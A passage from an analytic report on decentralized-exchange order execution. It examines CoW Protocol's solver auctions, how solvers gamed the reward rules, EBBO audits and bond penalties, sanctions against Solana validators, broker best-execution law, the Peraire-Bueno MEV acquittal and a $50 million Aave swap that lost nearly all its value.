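The dispersion of small orders among solvers isn't necessarily good for users either. If a big solver stops bidding on small orders, the concentration index falls even though those users have lost a bidder. Solvers had a financial reason to stop. CoW Protocol's *CIP-85* calculates that the solver handling the most small trades earned only 3.3 ETH from them in the 12 weeks to late February 2026, and would have earned 25.3 ETH under the consistency rewards that CoW then proposed.

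Zhang found no statistically significant change in average execution quality. The best estimate is an improvement of 2.8 basis points. Zhang estimates that the study would detect a change of about 7 basis points four times out of five, and smaller changes less often.

That threshold is higher than the gain of 4 to 5 basis points that Bachu and colleagues found on the other two venues. If CoW's average advantage was similar, the reform could have eliminated it without the test detecting the loss. The test also pools all orders, so it can't show whether prices got worse for large orders, where concentration rose.

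The data seem too noisy to reliably detect a change of 7 basis points. A simpler comparison between CoW and UniswapX gave an apparent drop of 25 basis points, which Zhang rightly rejects because prices on the two venues were already moving differently before the reform. When Zhang assigned the reform at random, gaps at least that large appeared about half the time.

### How few solvers are enough?

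The auction formula from the previous section gives a rough idea. Suppose again that each solver is equally likely to beat the pool by anything from 0 to 100 USDC. With k solvers, the user's average gain is 100 × (k − 1) / (k + 1):

| Solvers bidding | User's average gain over the pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 USDC |
| 2 | 33 USDC |
| 3 | 50 USDC |
| 5 | 67 USDC |
| 10 | 82 USDC |

Losing one of three competing solvers costs the user about 17 USDC, while losing one of ten costs less than 2 USDC. If all the solvers trade in the same pools at nearly the same cost, two may be enough, since neither can take much from the user without losing the order to the other.

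The number of solvers who can seriously compete for a particular order matters more than the total, and it may be far below CoW's 22. In 2025, Barter, then CoW's largest solver with 28.2% of the market, bought the code of its rival Copium and hoped to pass 50% of it, according to Blockworks' *Barter buys rival solver codebase to expand CoW Swap dominance*. CoW said it wasn't its role to dictate how the market consolidates. Barter's chief executive argued in DL News' *Ethereum’s solver wars heat up as $19bn Barter acquires competitor Copium* that the deal wouldn't hurt competition because solvers specialize in different kinds of orders.

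This is a weak defense. If solvers specialize, each order has fewer serious bidders, and a specialist can win while returning little to the user, as in Canidio and Henneke's model. Barter's later record is more reassuring, because its large market share evidently didn't protect it from competitors. By Zhang's count, it lost about 19 percentage points of share after the reform, while Rizzolver and two others gained.

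Market shares don't show whether a solver wins because it is excellent or because no other solver is seriously competing. The gap between the best bid and the next best is more informative, and CoW already calculates something close to it for its rewards. From October 2025, CoW paid out roughly 45% to 70% of its Ethereum revenue as rewards, and after the reform its fees across all networks were about 5.6 basis points of volume. Very roughly, then, winners beat the next-best outcome by at least 2.5 basis points on average, and probably by more, because the cap limits the largest rewards. If winners offered only enough to beat the runner-up, users would lose at least that much, and Zhang's test would probably not detect the loss.

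### Why capital matters for large orders

On a small order, gas is a large part of the cost, so a solver can win with efficient software. On a large order, the main cost comes from the order moving the price against the user, which is why the 100 ETH sale in the first section fetched only 1,818 USDC per ETH. A market maker could pay the user 1,990 USDC per ETH from its own stock, then sell the ETH elsewhere at close to 2,000. It would need nearly 200,000 USDC on hand and would bear the risk that ETH falls before it sells.

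Zhang argues that the reform had this effect because it favored solvers with large inventories, but the paper assumes this in its model and doesn't measure inventories. Yuminaga and colleagues found mixed evidence. For PEPE orders above $75,000, the share filled from pools fell quickly as market makers took over. For ether and USDC orders above $300,000, the share filled from pools rose. This may be partly because many of these orders went to CoW, where solvers filled over 85% of trades from pools, whereas UniswapX filled over 85% of its volume from market makers. Inventory probably matters most when an order is large compared with the available pools.

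A solver without its own inventory can ask market makers for quotes, which was Copium's strength. But the market makers decide which solvers get access, so a newcomer with better software may still be unable to compete for the largest orders.

### Would users notice worse prices?

After CoW introduced its fee of 2 basis points, bots that swapped closely related tokens, such as one dollar-pegged token for another, left in large numbers. CoW cut the fee on those pairs to 0.3 basis points on 3 February 2026. The wider market was also shrinking, so the fee doesn't explain the whole fall in volume.

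These traders could tell whether they were getting a good price, though, because CoW displayed the fee and they knew what the tokens should be worth. Someone buying PEPE has no such reference price. Five basis points on a $2,000 trade is one dollar, and the price can easily move by more than that while the order waits. The blockchain can verify that a solver respected the limit price but, as Chitra and colleagues note, not that the user got the best price available anywhere.

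Much larger differences go unnoticed in the stock market. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts at five US brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46%, excluding commissions. Schwarz calls the difference huge and says "nobody knows it" in WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022).

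Brokers could watch for worse prices on their customers' behalf, but most don't seem to act on them. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) finds that brokers keep sending orders to the more expensive wholesalers (the firms that fill the orders). In the paper's simulation, routing orders by wholesalers' past performance would have cut trading costs by 34%. Competition still had some effect, since existing wholesalers reduced costs by 14% after a new one entered.

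A solver auction has an advantage because it compares offers on every order, so a solver whose prices get worse can lose the next order even if no user complains. But if all the bids get worse together, the auction still picks the best of them, and an ordinary user has almost no way to tell that prices have worsened.

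## How do solvers game the competition?

CoW Protocol has rewritten its reward rules several times because solvers kept finding ways to earn more without getting users better trades. CoW paid for things that usually accompany good service, such as a winning bid or an attractive quote, and some solvers found they could produce these without serving users well.

### Paying to win

In 2022, CoW ranked solutions by users' surplus plus fees, minus gas costs, and paid the winner a fixed number of COW tokens per order. If a trade brought in less than the solver had promised, CoW's contract paid the user the difference from its own reserves, and CoW charged the solver at the end of the week. If the trade brought in more, CoW kept the excess, according to an early CoW Protocol design document, so the solver gained nothing by promising less than the trade would bring in.

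Haris Angelidakis of CoW's team describes how solvers exploited this in *"Pennying" as a strategy to win more auctions* (2022). A user wants to sell 1 ETH for at least 1,500 USDC, and a solver finds a pool that pays 1,510. The solver promises 1,515. If it wins, it owes CoW 5 USDC for the shortfall but collects 85 COW, then worth about $10, and comes out about $5 ahead.

Overstating the price worked because the best bids were usually close together. A participant in the forum discussion looked at about 1,000 auctions with at least five solutions each. On average, the best solution was worth $12 more than the second best, but a few very large gaps accounted for much of that. In 81% of the auctions the gap was $5 or less, so a solver could often win by overstating the price by a few dollars.

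Users gained from pennying because they received the overstated price, and some participants saw no reason to stop it. But it hurt CoW, which had intended its tokens to pay for better solvers, and honest solvers who lost auctions. Users could eventually have lost too if a rich solver had kept overbidding until its rivals gave up.

Token holders banned pennying in September 2022. Under the procedure that harisang and marco (2022), in *Rules of the Solver Competition Update*, proposed, CoW's team first investigates together with the solver, then gives it a week to fix the problem. If that fails, token holders vote on whether to slash it. (harisang is Angelidakis's name on the forum.)

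Critics of the ban expected solvers to find other ways of losing money on a trade to win the reward, so they wanted to change the reward instead. Holloway's *A 2nd Price Solver Competition* recommended a second-price auction, partly because it resists pennying, and CoW adopted one in early 2023. In the example, suppose a rival can honestly promise 1,513 USDC. The solver that promises 1,515 still wins, but its reward is only 2 USDC, before gas and fees, and it still owes the 5 USDC by which its route falls short of its promise. It loses 3 USDC, the amount by which its route was worse than the rival's.

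The new system had a different weakness because solvers reported their score separately from their solution. A solver could win with an inflated score while giving the user an ordinary price. In *Auction model for solver rewards*, felixhenneke and harisang (2023) acknowledged that the reward alone didn't make solvers maximize users' surplus, and promised stricter best-price audits. CoW now calculates the score from the solution.

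### Crediting the wrong party

A batch's total score doesn't show how the solver divided the gains. In early 2025, CoW's team found that one solver had repeatedly shifted surplus from users to CoW AMMs, pools that trade in CoW's auctions and can receive surplus as users do.

*Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* (2025), a post on CoW's forum, works through one of these trades. A user sold ether for cbBTC, a token backed by bitcoin, and received 29.6442 cbBTC. A good route through Uniswap would have returned about 29.67. The difference of about 0.026 cbBTC was then worth 0.862 ETH. The pool's surplus was much larger.

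CoW's best-price audit couldn't catch this because it compares trades with a limited set of simple routes. The best of those routes would have returned only 25.97 cbBTC. The user was shortchanged despite receiving 14% more than the audit required.

CoW had banned intentional surplus shifting years earlier. But its test for shifting didn't give a clear answer for every batch, so the team could only apply it after the trade. The monitoring system had flagged some of the trades, but the team was busy and didn't look into the alerts in time. The team started investigating on 24 March 2025, several days before the problem became public. In a few early cases, the solver repaid users the full amount shifted.

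The post doesn't explain the solver's motive, but the scoring rule counted surplus credited to the pool as much as surplus credited to the user. A solver could therefore win a user's order with gains that the user never received.

The fair combinatorial auction, adopted that May, would reject a batch like this only if another solver had bid on the user's order alone, using the Uniswap route.

### Quotes that the solver doesn't honor

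Before a user signs an order, CoW Swap asks solvers for quotes and uses the winning quote to set the limit price. From July 2023, CoW paid the solver with the winning quote a fixed reward if any solver later filled the order. CoW DAO's *CIP-27*, which introduced the reward, let only solvers provide quotes, because outsiders might offer prices that no solver could match. But solvers did this too. A solver could quote too high, leave the order for someone else to fill and still collect the reward.

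*Aligning quoting and solving behavior of solvers* (Angelidakis and Henneke, 2025) reports that some orders executed below the quoted price, while others executed late or not at all. For the five most active quoters on Ethereum, 68% of orders executed below the quote. For comparison, a team member recalled that in 2022 the price had moved against honest quotes in about 25% of trades.

The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. A second analysis used the gas costs solvers actually paid and found a shortfall in just over half of Ethereum trades. But for one solver, the share was about 70%, and its typical shortfall was 0.01%, or $1 on a $10,000 trade. A user comparing quotes between apps could easily choose the wrong app over a difference that small.

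On Base, bots were trading the same tokens back and forth at tight limit prices. CoW pays quote rewards only on market orders, whose limit price is no better than the quote, so an inflated quote made more of the bots' orders eligible. The team member said the reward was about 50 cents per quote and the median trade on Base was about $15, so CoW was paying over 3% of the value of a typical trade, far more than it could earn back in fees.

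In August 2025 token holders approved CIP-72, which added a condition for earning the reward. In at least one auction for the order, the quoting solver had to bid at least as much as it had quoted, though it didn't have to win. The bid also had to pass the fairness test. Otherwise a solver could have combined it with a terrible offer for another user's order, knowing that CoW would reject the pair.

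Angelidakis applied the condition to orders from June 2025:

| Network | Quotes eligible under the old rule | Quotes eligible under the new rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 97,765 | 12,979 | 87% |
| Base | 163,928 | 18,130 | 89% |

This doesn't mean that almost nine in ten quotes were dishonest. Some prices moved, and the old rule didn't require a solver to bid on an order it had quoted. But if prices move against an honest quote only about a quarter of the time, those movements explain only a small part of the reduction.

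Solvers worried that they would lose rewards for honest quotes. The final version of *Aligning quoting and solving behavior of solvers* (harisang, felixhenneke and hchone, 2025), which went to a vote, therefore raised the maximum reward by 15% to 20% on most networks.

The condition also didn't stop a solver from winning with a fake quote slightly above everyone else's. That solver would earn nothing, but neither would the honest solver it beat. Angelidakis agreed that this was possible, but thought a penalty might be too harsh on honest solvers when prices were volatile.

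CoW has since dropped the flat reward. Under CoW Protocol's current rules, the five quotes closest to the executed price share a budget for each order in proportion to 1/e², where e is the quote's relative error. A quote off by 0.01% earns four times as much as one off by 0.02%. A fake high quote no longer takes the whole reward from an honest one.

This could create a new problem. A quote that exactly matches the executed price takes the whole budget for that order, so a solver that expects to fill the order has a small incentive to deliver exactly what it quoted, even if it could deliver more. There is no evidence that solvers do this, and competition for the order should limit it.

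### Bids that may never have to work

CoW's weekly pool for consistent solvers had a similar weakness. CoW first planned to share it among solvers according to how many executed orders each had bid on. CoW Protocol warned in its proposal that solvers could submit bids they never intended to execute, and that such bids "leave no trace from an execution". In CoW Protocol's simulation of the 12 weeks to late February 2026, the pool received 469 ETH, about 45% of all solver rewards on Ethereum.

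In the forum discussion *Second price auction is broken for small orders since CIP-74*, a member of CoW's team said they hadn't seen this behavior under an earlier version of the consistency reward, but thought it could still happen with many solvers and less supervision.

The rule in force since June 2026 multiplies a solver's share of the total surplus offered on each order by the percentage of its wins that it settled on time. In CoW's example, four solvers offer 0.2 ETH of surplus in total on an order. A solver that offers 0.1 ETH and settles 80% of its wins gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. A solver that offers 0.001 ETH and settles half of its wins gets 0.0025. A solver now earns little from a bid unless it offers enough that it might win and have to settle the order.

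### Tying up rivals' money

A solver could also win more orders by leaving its rivals with no money to fill them. *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (Augusto, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in markets where users move tokens from one blockchain to another. The solver pays the user from its own funds on the destination chain and gets its money back later, after a median of about 16 minutes on deBridge and 21 on Mayan Swift. Across's documentation implies a wait of about two hours.

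The attack has two steps:

1. The attacker places large orders of its own. Rival solvers fill them and run short of money until their refunds arrive.
2. The attacker, who is also a solver, fills other users' orders while its rivals can't bid.

The attacker needs plenty of capital but gets most of it back, because the rivals really do fill its orders. The main cost is fees:

cost of the first step = α × L × F + gas

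Here L is the rivals' total funds, α is the share the attacker has to tie up, and F is the protocol's fee rate. The attack is profitable if the attacker earns more from other users' orders than this cost, the cost of filling those orders, and any losses from moving large sums between tokens combined.

Augusto and colleagues collected 3.5 million orders worth $9.24 billion from June to November 2025. They did not observe any attacks. Instead, they inserted simulated ones into the historical data. The table shows attacks lasting 1,000 seconds on transfers to Ethereum, started when solvers' funds were at least one standard deviation below their median:

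| Bridge | Solvers' profit margin | Solvers' total funds | Profitable attacks | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deBridge | 1.129% | $514,000 | 80.5% | $286 profit |
| Mayan Swift | 0.381% | $600,000 | 1.3% | $195 loss |
| Across | 0.018% | $8.9 million | 0% | $2,829 loss |

High margins and limited funds made deBridge the easiest target. When the researchers applied Across's margin to deBridge, the average attack lost $69. Duration also affected profitability, and only 26% of 300-second attacks on deBridge were profitable.

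An attacker can reduce the cost by targeting orders that only some solvers bid on. Two deBridge solvers never filled USDC orders above $500, so the attacker could ignore their funds. It then had to tie up only about $41,000, or 13% of the total, at an average cost of $17. In the simulation, 96% of these attacks were profitable. (The paper also gives deBridge's fee as 1.3%, which would raise the cost to $533 and turn the average profit into a loss. That figure is probably an average pushed up by small transfers, on which a flat charge weighs more heavily.)

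An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could target all three bridges. The median cost of a 1,000-second attack was $239 on deBridge, $337 on Mayan Swift and $2,886 on Across, and such an attack stopped between 23 and 43 orders.

The profits are uncertain because the simulation assumes that rival solvers do nothing for almost 17 minutes, when they could add funds or raise their prices. Augusto and colleagues found no sign that solvers topped up automatically when funds ran low, but solvers had had no reason to. The simulation may also understate the attacker's profit, because it uses solvers' historical margins, and an attacker with no rivals left could give users worse prices.

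Faster refunds would shorten the attack, and fees that rise as solvers' funds run low would make it more expensive. Lower solver margins would also help but might drive honest solvers away. The study didn't test how solvers would respond to any of these changes.

### Telling manipulation from error and inability

About a week after CoW's second-price auction began, the solver SeaSolver started winning many auctions with inflated scores. *Report on the first two weeks of CIP-20* (2023) attributes the inflated scores to a bug in how SeaSolver calculated them. Users got worse prices than they should have, and SeaSolver lost about 0.5 ETH.

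SeaSolver's loss suggests an honest mistake only because its rewards didn't cover it. In 2022, solvers that overstated prices also lost money on each trade but made it back from the reward. CoW's team admitted it had no good metric for overbidding.

Patterns across many trades can help identify gaming, but they can also mislead. In August 2022, some solvers' shortfalls clustered around zero and others' around a small loss, which CoW took as a sign of pennying. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a solver could lose $1 on each of 99 trades and gain $99 on the hundredth. That solver breaks even overall and may be estimating its costs correctly, yet its typical trade looks like pennying. Quotes raise the same difficulty. On several networks, some solvers' results clustered at the same small shortfall, which suggests a deliberate strategy, but a single shortfall could just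 mean that the price moved.

An order that a solver wins but doesn't fill is even harder to interpret. The transaction may have failed, the solver may have run out of money, or it may have decided that the penalty was cheaper than filling the order. For most pairs on Ethereum, the penalty on a $100,000 order is at most $10. If the price moves against the solver by 0.05%, filling that order costs it $50. *Contingent Fees in Order Flow Auctions*, a theoretical study on Flashbots' forum, predicts that winners will execute less often when more of their payment depends on execution. In its model, a reputation system only partly fixes this unless its designers calibrate it perfectly.

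CoW can reduce a solver's share of the weekly pool without knowing why the solver failed to settle, although this also penalizes solvers who were just unlucky. But before a solver can be slashed for pennying, somebody has to decide what the solver meant to do, because CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules* define pennying as intentional.

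## What happens to executors who cheat?

CoW's EBBO (Ethereum's Best Bid and Offer) rule requires a solver to give each user at least as much as the user could have got from a fixed list of popular exchanges. A solver that delivers less owes the user the difference, even if it made an honest mistake.

CoW's smart contract can't apply this rule, because it enforces only the limit price. CoW Protocol relies instead on "social consensus", an approach set out in *CIP-11*, an early governance proposal. Software flags suspicious trades after they settle, and token holders vote on penalties. Checking prices before each trade would protect users better, but the team explained in *Towards formalizing EBBO rules*, a discussion on CoW's forum, that this check would take too long. An auction then contained over 2,000 orders, and the team would have needed to find the best route for all of them.

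### How CoW audits a trade

EBBO takes its name from the National Best Bid and Offer, the best prices quoted across US stock exchanges. For trades on Ethereum, *CIP-52* (Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke, 2024) lists four exchanges, including Uniswap, and eight common tokens. A reference route can either use any pool on those exchanges that trades the user's two tokens directly or pass through one of the common tokens.

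Suppose a user sells 100 WETH for COW. One pool trades the pair directly and would pay about 500,000 COW. A second route, through the token GNO, would pay about 333,000. Sending two-thirds of the WETH to the direct pool and one-third through GNO would return about 600,000, because the price on each route moves less. A solver that used only the direct pool would owe the user 100,000 COW, before gas, even if the user's limit price was lower than 500,000.

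CoW Protocol's *EBBO violations* gives the current procedure:

1. CoW's team, the user or anyone else spots a bad trade within three months. The team picks a moment between the start of the auction and the settlement, and works out a reference route at that moment. The violation is the surplus from that route minus the surplus the user actually received.
2. The team tells the solver how much it owes. If the solver repays the user within 72 hours, CoW closes the case.
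3. Within the same 72 hours, the solver can challenge the finding once by naming a different moment. The team can then propose a new reference route for that moment, which the solver can't challenge.
4. If the solver doesn't pay, CoW puts it on a denylist and publishes the calculation. Three days later, token holders vote. If they agree, CoW takes the refund from the solver's bond and pays the user. If they don't, the solver returns to work.

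There is no minimum amount, because solvers could then shortchange users by slightly less than the minimum.

### False alarms and missed violations

Most false alarms have come from pool prices that moved during the auction. For the user selling 10 ETH, the pool would pay 19,802 USDC when the auction starts, but if somebody else sells 2 ETH first, it pays only 19,723. A solver that then delivers 19,730 has given the user more than the pool would, but an audit using the pool price from the start of the auction would find a violation of 72 USDC.

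The first draft of *CIP-52* handled this by testing the reference route in every block during the auction and using the worst result. A participant objected that this would take a lot of work and would still miss price changes within a block. The final rule tests one moment and leaves the solver to find one more favorable to it. This takes less work, but it also lets dishonest solvers pick whichever moment makes their price look best.

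Batches can cause false alarms too. In the earlier batch of two 10 ETH sales, each user got 19,608 USDC, though either could have got 19,802 alone. A test that looks at one order at a time would find that the solver owes each user 194 USDC, although the solver did nothing wrong.

The audit also misses violations. It can't catch a bad price on an unusual token if the best route needs more steps than the rule considers, and it missed the surplus shifting described in the previous section.

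CoW's team wanted to replace these checks, which took a lot of its time and gave it a lot of power. The team runs the monitoring, chooses the reference route and decides which cases to pursue, so users depend on its judgment. In *CIP-67*, Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues (2025) expected the fair combinatorial auction to make EBBO "almost obsolete".

The new auction seems unlikely to prevent every violation. The forum discussion gives two main causes, unfair batches and a lack of competition. The auction can reject an unfair batch, but if only one solver bids on an order, the audit is still the user's main protection beyond the limit price.

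### When is a penalty large enough?

Suppose a solver gains *g* by cheating, and loses *F* if somebody catches it, which happens with probability *p*. On average it makes *g* − *pF*, so the penalty deters a solver that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *g*

If the solver only has to repay what it took, then *F* equals *g* and the condition fails whenever *p* is less than 1. With a 60% chance of detection, a solver that takes $1,000 from a user still makes $400 on average. Slashing under the EBBO rule doesn't change this, because CoW takes only the amount of the refund from the bond.

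Repayment can still deter solvers that keep only part of what the user loses, for instance when a back-runner takes most of it. A solver that cheats more seriously could also lose its place in the competition, and CoW can slash more than the refund for systematic violations.

A solver could, in principle, lose its whole bond. CoW Protocol's *Setting up a bonding pool* puts the full bond at $500,000 in dollar-pegged tokens plus 1.5 million COW, which was worth about $500,000 when CoW DAO set the amount. The price of COW has since fallen, which has reduced the possible penalty. By May 2026, one solver's team valued the whole bond at about $750,000.

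The next table assumes that a cheating solver can keep 1% of an order and loses the full $750,000 if caught:

| Order value | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | 0.001% |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 0.13% |
| $10 million | $100,000 | 13% |
| $100 million | $1 million | Impossible |

Token holders are very unlikely to seize $750,000 over a missing $10, so the bond probably deters cheating on small orders less than its size suggests. On the largest orders, it wouldn't deter cheating even if detection were certain.

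A penalty set at a multiple of the gain would work better for violations of different sizes. If CoW catches a quarter of violations, the solver has to lose more than four times what it took for the penalty to deter cheating. A $750,000 bond could cover that for gains below $187,500. For larger gains, CoW would need larger bonds or a limit on the orders each solver can fill.

Larger bonds would keep out smaller solvers, and most solvers can't afford the current one. *CIP-44* (fleupold, 2024) reports that in May 2024 only two bonds covered all 20 solvers, and that CoW DAO had funded the one covering 14 of them. When a solver covered by a shared bond cheats, it puts other people's money at risk. CoW limits this risk by screening solvers and controlling the keys that most of them use to submit trades.

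harisang and notsoformal (2026), in *CIP-Draft*, proposed making it easier for solvers to build up bonds of their own. Part of their reasoning was that one solver's large-scale misconduct could drain the shared pool and stop all the others from working. Under the draft, a solver could take control of its own submissions with a reduced bond of $200,000. With that bond, deterring theft from the $10 million order in the table would require a 50% chance of detection.

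The draft would also withhold 20% of each solver's rewards to build its bond. One solver's team replied that even a top solver would need about 16 years to build the full bond this way, which implies that a top solver earns roughly $230,000 a year in rewards. The threat of losing that income is serious for a solver that plans to stay in business, and probably deters more everyday cheating than the refund does. It is much weaker for a solver that is about to quit, or that could take several years' income from one order.

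### A penalty for an accident

In 2024 CoW slashed a solver's bond although nobody accused the solver of cheating. *CIP-55* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024) describes how the solver, GlueX, deployed a new contract on 7 November and gave it permission to move seven kinds of token out of CoW's settlement contract. A bug let outsiders use that permission, and bots took $76,783 in 67 transactions, most of it within five minutes.

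The money came from fees that CoW had collected, so no user lost anything. CoW's team acknowledged the alert within a minute and contained the problem in 38 minutes. It put GlueX on the denylist and cancelled the permissions. GlueX publicly accepted the blame and repaid everything the next day, and CoW later let it back in. The slashing vote, which passed almost unanimously that December, was a formality that moved the money from the shared bond to CoW's own account.

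Chris and Angelidakis found no malicious intent, and the facts support them. Outside bots took the money, and GlueX repaid all of it a day later, which a thief would have had little reason to do. Chris and Angelidakis considered charging GlueX extra for the work and stress it had caused, but decided against it because CoW had no rule for such a charge and the loss was an accident.

Charging only for the damage makes sense here. The theft was visible on the ledger and set off an alarm almost immediately, so *p* was close to 1 and GlueX bore the full cost of its carelessness. A solver that gives users slightly worse prices is much less likely to be caught, so making it repay only what CoW finds is too lenient.

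### Removing validators on Solana

Solana's equivalent of a denylist targets validators. A validator's share of blocks depends on its stake, which is the tokens that it and others have committed to it. Many holders put their tokens into stake pools, which divide them among validators. A pool can therefore punish a validator by moving tokens to other validators.

In June 2024, the Solana Foundation removed more than 30 operators from its delegation program over sandwich attacks. SolanaFloor's *Solana Foundation Defends Users Against Sandwich Attacks* quotes the foundation's head of validator relations as saying the decisions were final. But the operators lost only a subsidy and could still produce blocks, as CoinDesk's *Solana Heavyweights Wage War Against Private Mempool Operators* (2024) points out.

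Jito's stake pool also blacklisted validators, but *JIP-15*, a later proposal to its token holders, estimated that about 14% of the pool's validators were still taking part in private mempools. *JIP-22* then set up a committee to remove any validator whose sandwiching exceeded a threshold. The proposal specifies removal for 50 epochs, or roughly 100 days, with 14 days to submit evidence for an appeal, but its description of the committee's role makes removal indefinite and calls the approach "shoot first". In October 2025 Jito removed another 15 validators, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Jito cracks down on Solana validators after on-chain report exposes MEV abuse*.

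For a while, a validator that lost stake in one pool could buy it from another. Marinade, then the second-largest pool, gave stake to whichever validators bid the most. Blockworks' *Solana stake pools weigh yield against punishing sandwichers* reports complaints from some validators that only those involved in sandwiching could afford the price. Helius' *Solana MEV Report* describes a validator linked to sandwiching that gained stake despite earlier sanctions. The bids raised returns for Marinade's holders, so the pool had a reason not to scrutinize the bidders. Marinade began blocking suspect validators in February 2025.

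Heimbach and colleagues measured attacks before and after each of these steps. As before, suspect validators are those with more than 1.5 times their fair share of attacks:

| Period starts | What happened | Attacks per day | Spread over several blocks | In suspect validators' blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Jito closes its transaction feed | 28,000 | 13% | 7% |
| June 2024 | Solana Foundation removes validators | 46,000 | 15% | 16% |
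| February 2025 | Marinade blocks validators | 26,000 | 79% | 9% |
| October 2025 | Jito's pool removes more validators | 20,000 | 96% | 2% |

Attacks averaged 26,127 a day through 2025 and 20,663 after the October removals, a drop of about a fifth. This could easily have happened without deterrence, because attacks depend heavily on how much people trade small tokens. The study has no comparison group of similar validators that faced no threat of removal. After the first removals, in June 2024, attacks increased by more than half.

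The attacks also changed form. An attacker who spreads the three trades over several blocks, usually from different validators, has less use for a cooperative validator than one who needs all three side by side in one block. The pools punished only validators, so the bots' operators kept their profits and could change their methods. The share of attacks in suspect validators' blocks fell, but this doesn't prove that validators feared punishment, since a validator that loses stake produces fewer blocks and so has fewer chances to take part.

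Jito's threshold could allow a better test. If the threat of removal works, then after the rule took effect, validators just below the threshold should have cut back on cheating more than validators that don't depend on Jito's stake.

### What the law requires of brokers

US stockbrokers have a legal duty of best execution. Rule 5310 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires them to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for an order, so that the customer gets the most favorable price possible under prevailing conditions. They must also regularly review the quality of their executions.

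This duty mainly covers how a broker chooses where to send orders, so one bad price doesn't prove a violation. EBBO is stricter about individual trades, because a solver owes the difference however careful it was. But EBBO covers only a short list of exchanges. It is also enforced by CoW's token holders, whereas FINRA and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can investigate and fine brokers.

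Those fines can exceed the harm. In 2020, the SEC found that the broker Robinhood had cost its customers $34.1 million through poor prices, and Robinhood paid $65 million to settle. If Robinhood had gained as much as its customers lost, a penalty that size would deter a broker that expected at least a 52% chance of getting caught. The duty evidently still allows large differences in trading costs between brokers. Schwarz and colleagues found that average costs were more than six times as high at one broker account as at another.

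Brokers also face rules on payment for order flow, in which a market maker pays a broker to send it customers' orders. The US allows these payments but makes brokers publish regular reports on where they route orders and what they receive in return. The European Union has banned the practice, and the last national exemptions are due to end in June 2026.

The refunds that Ethereum's builders pay to wallets are very similar. But the US disclosure rules apply to brokers that handle securities, and no equivalent rule clearly covers wallets or builders.

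The broker's duty doesn't fit solvers and builders well. A broker accepts a customer's order and acts on the customer's behalf. A solver bids for the order and may trade against the user from its own stock, and a builder usually has no relationship with the user. The EU's law on crypto-assets (MiCA) requires firms that execute clients' orders to seek the best possible result, and bans payments for routing those orders. However, it exempts services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary, and it is unclear how much of a solver network that exemption covers.

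The SEC once proposed making the stock market work a little more like CoW. Its Rule 615 would have put many small investors' orders up for auction before a market maker could fill them, but the SEC withdrew it in 2025. Flashbots' *Illuminate the Order Flow* compares that plan with Ethereum and argues that open competition could keep crypto from relying on a handful of market makers, as the stock market does. But block building on Ethereum still became concentrated, and two builders came to produce most blocks.

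### The Peraire-Bueno case

Fraud law applies to everyone, including strangers who owe the user no duty. The first major fraud case over MEV ended in an acquittal. Prosecutors had accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of stealing $25 million from trading bots in 12 seconds in April 2023.

The brothers exploited the bots' strategy by sending transactions that looked like purchases worth sandwiching. The bots bundled their own trades around these transactions. When one of the brothers' validators had its turn to propose a block, they sent the relay an invalid signature. The relay should have kept the block's contents secret until it had a valid commitment to that block, but a bug made it reveal them. The brothers then published a different block that replaced their purchases with sales, so they sold their tokens after the bots had bought but before the bots could resell.

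Prosecutors said the invalid signature and the switch from buying to selling were both deceptions. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades in the block, DL News reports. In 2025 the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, then asked to file a brief supporting the brothers' motion for acquittal.

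Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she ruled that prosecutors had failed to show a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. A false statement is material if it could influence the recipient's decision. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the brothers had falsified some fields in the block header they sent, but that these fields had no effect on what the relay did.

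Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She stressed that she wasn't deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or broken some other law. Prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury, so this one is probably final, but it doesn't bind other judges.

By the ruling's reasoning, fraud would be hard to prove against a searcher who sandwiches an ordinary user's trade from the public mempool, because the searcher usually tells the user nothing, true or false. The case would be stronger against an executor that has made promises. A private channel that advertises protection from front-running and then sells its users' trades to attackers has made a false statement that users relied on, though someone would still have to trace the leak back to it.

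## How did a $50 million order return $36,000?

A user can lose almost all the value of a trade even if no one attacks it or violates its limit price. On 12 March 2026, a user of Aave, a lending service on Ethereum, swapped about $50.4 million of USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, for AAVE tokens worth about $36,000. Aave's website passed the order to CoW Protocol, whose contract paid slightly more than the minimum in the user's signed order.

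### How a terrible quote became the limit price

The user had USDT on deposit at Aave and wanted to exchange it for a deposit of AAVE. Aave represents these deposits with tokens called aEthUSDT and aEthAAVE. A solver therefore had to redeem the aEthUSDT for USDT, trade the USDT for AAVE, and deposit the AAVE at Aave. Each step uses gas, which affected the outcome.

Aave and CoW both published reports two days later, which The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) covers in full. When Aave's interface requested a price from CoW, three solvers replied. The best quotes were worth $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%. But CoW checks quotes by simulating them, and an outdated setting rejected any route that needed more than 12 million units of gas. The only quote that passed was an offer of about 329 AAVE from "Solver A", while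 the user's money would have bought about 454,000 AAVE at the market price.

The interface subtracted its automatic slippage tolerance of 1.21% from the quote, which gave a minimum of 324.95 AAVE. This minimum offered no protection because the quote itself was over a thousand times too low.

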